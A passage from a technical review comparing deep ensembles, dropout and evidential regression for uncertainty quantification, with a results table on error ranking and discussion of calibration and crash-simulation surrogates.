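|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose, all voxels | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
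| Radiation dose, patient averages | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Solubility, descriptor network | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Solubility, graph network | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Redox potential, descriptor network | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Redox potential, graph network | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Wrong pixels in segmentation | 0.38 | 0.57 | – |

The most consistent finding is that ensembles rank errors better than dropout. The ensemble leads in five of the seven rows, and it also did better in the earlier studies of radiation doses and molecules. Both exceptions come from the same graph network, where disagreement among the ensemble's members was almost unrelated to the errors. The ensemble's lead is sometimes small, and it needs several training runs.

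That finding doesn't extend to calibration. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports an exception. A ten-network ensemble predicted simulated car-bumper crashes more accurately than dropout (2.89% mean error versus 4.50%), but its intervals contained fewer than half as many of the true values as they should have. Dropout's intervals achieved full coverage, and the method needed about a tenth as much training.

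The paper's explanation is that the simulations differed only in two metal thicknesses, so nearly all the networks learned similar solutions and agreed even where they were wrong. Disagreement among the networks can't reveal an error they all share. Shared errors could also limit how well the ensemble's uncertainty ranks its errors, but the coverage results don't test that.

The evidential model leads dropout in five of the six rows that include it, and leads the ensemble in four. These six rows come from only two studies, so the support for a general lead is weaker than it looks. Tan and colleagues tuned the evidential model to track errors, and with the descriptor network in the study by Yin and colleagues, simply predicting a variance worked just as well. The results for atomic forces also count against a general lead, as do those on ImageNet, where the evidential model lost its advantage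 at similar accuracy.

Both studies also compared the evidential model with an ensemble whose uncertainty came only from the disagreement between its members. Neither tested an ensemble whose members each predict a noise variance, which would be a stronger baseline. Until someone tests one, evidential regression is worth trying when only one training run is possible, but there is little reason to expect it to rank errors better than an ensemble that includes noise.
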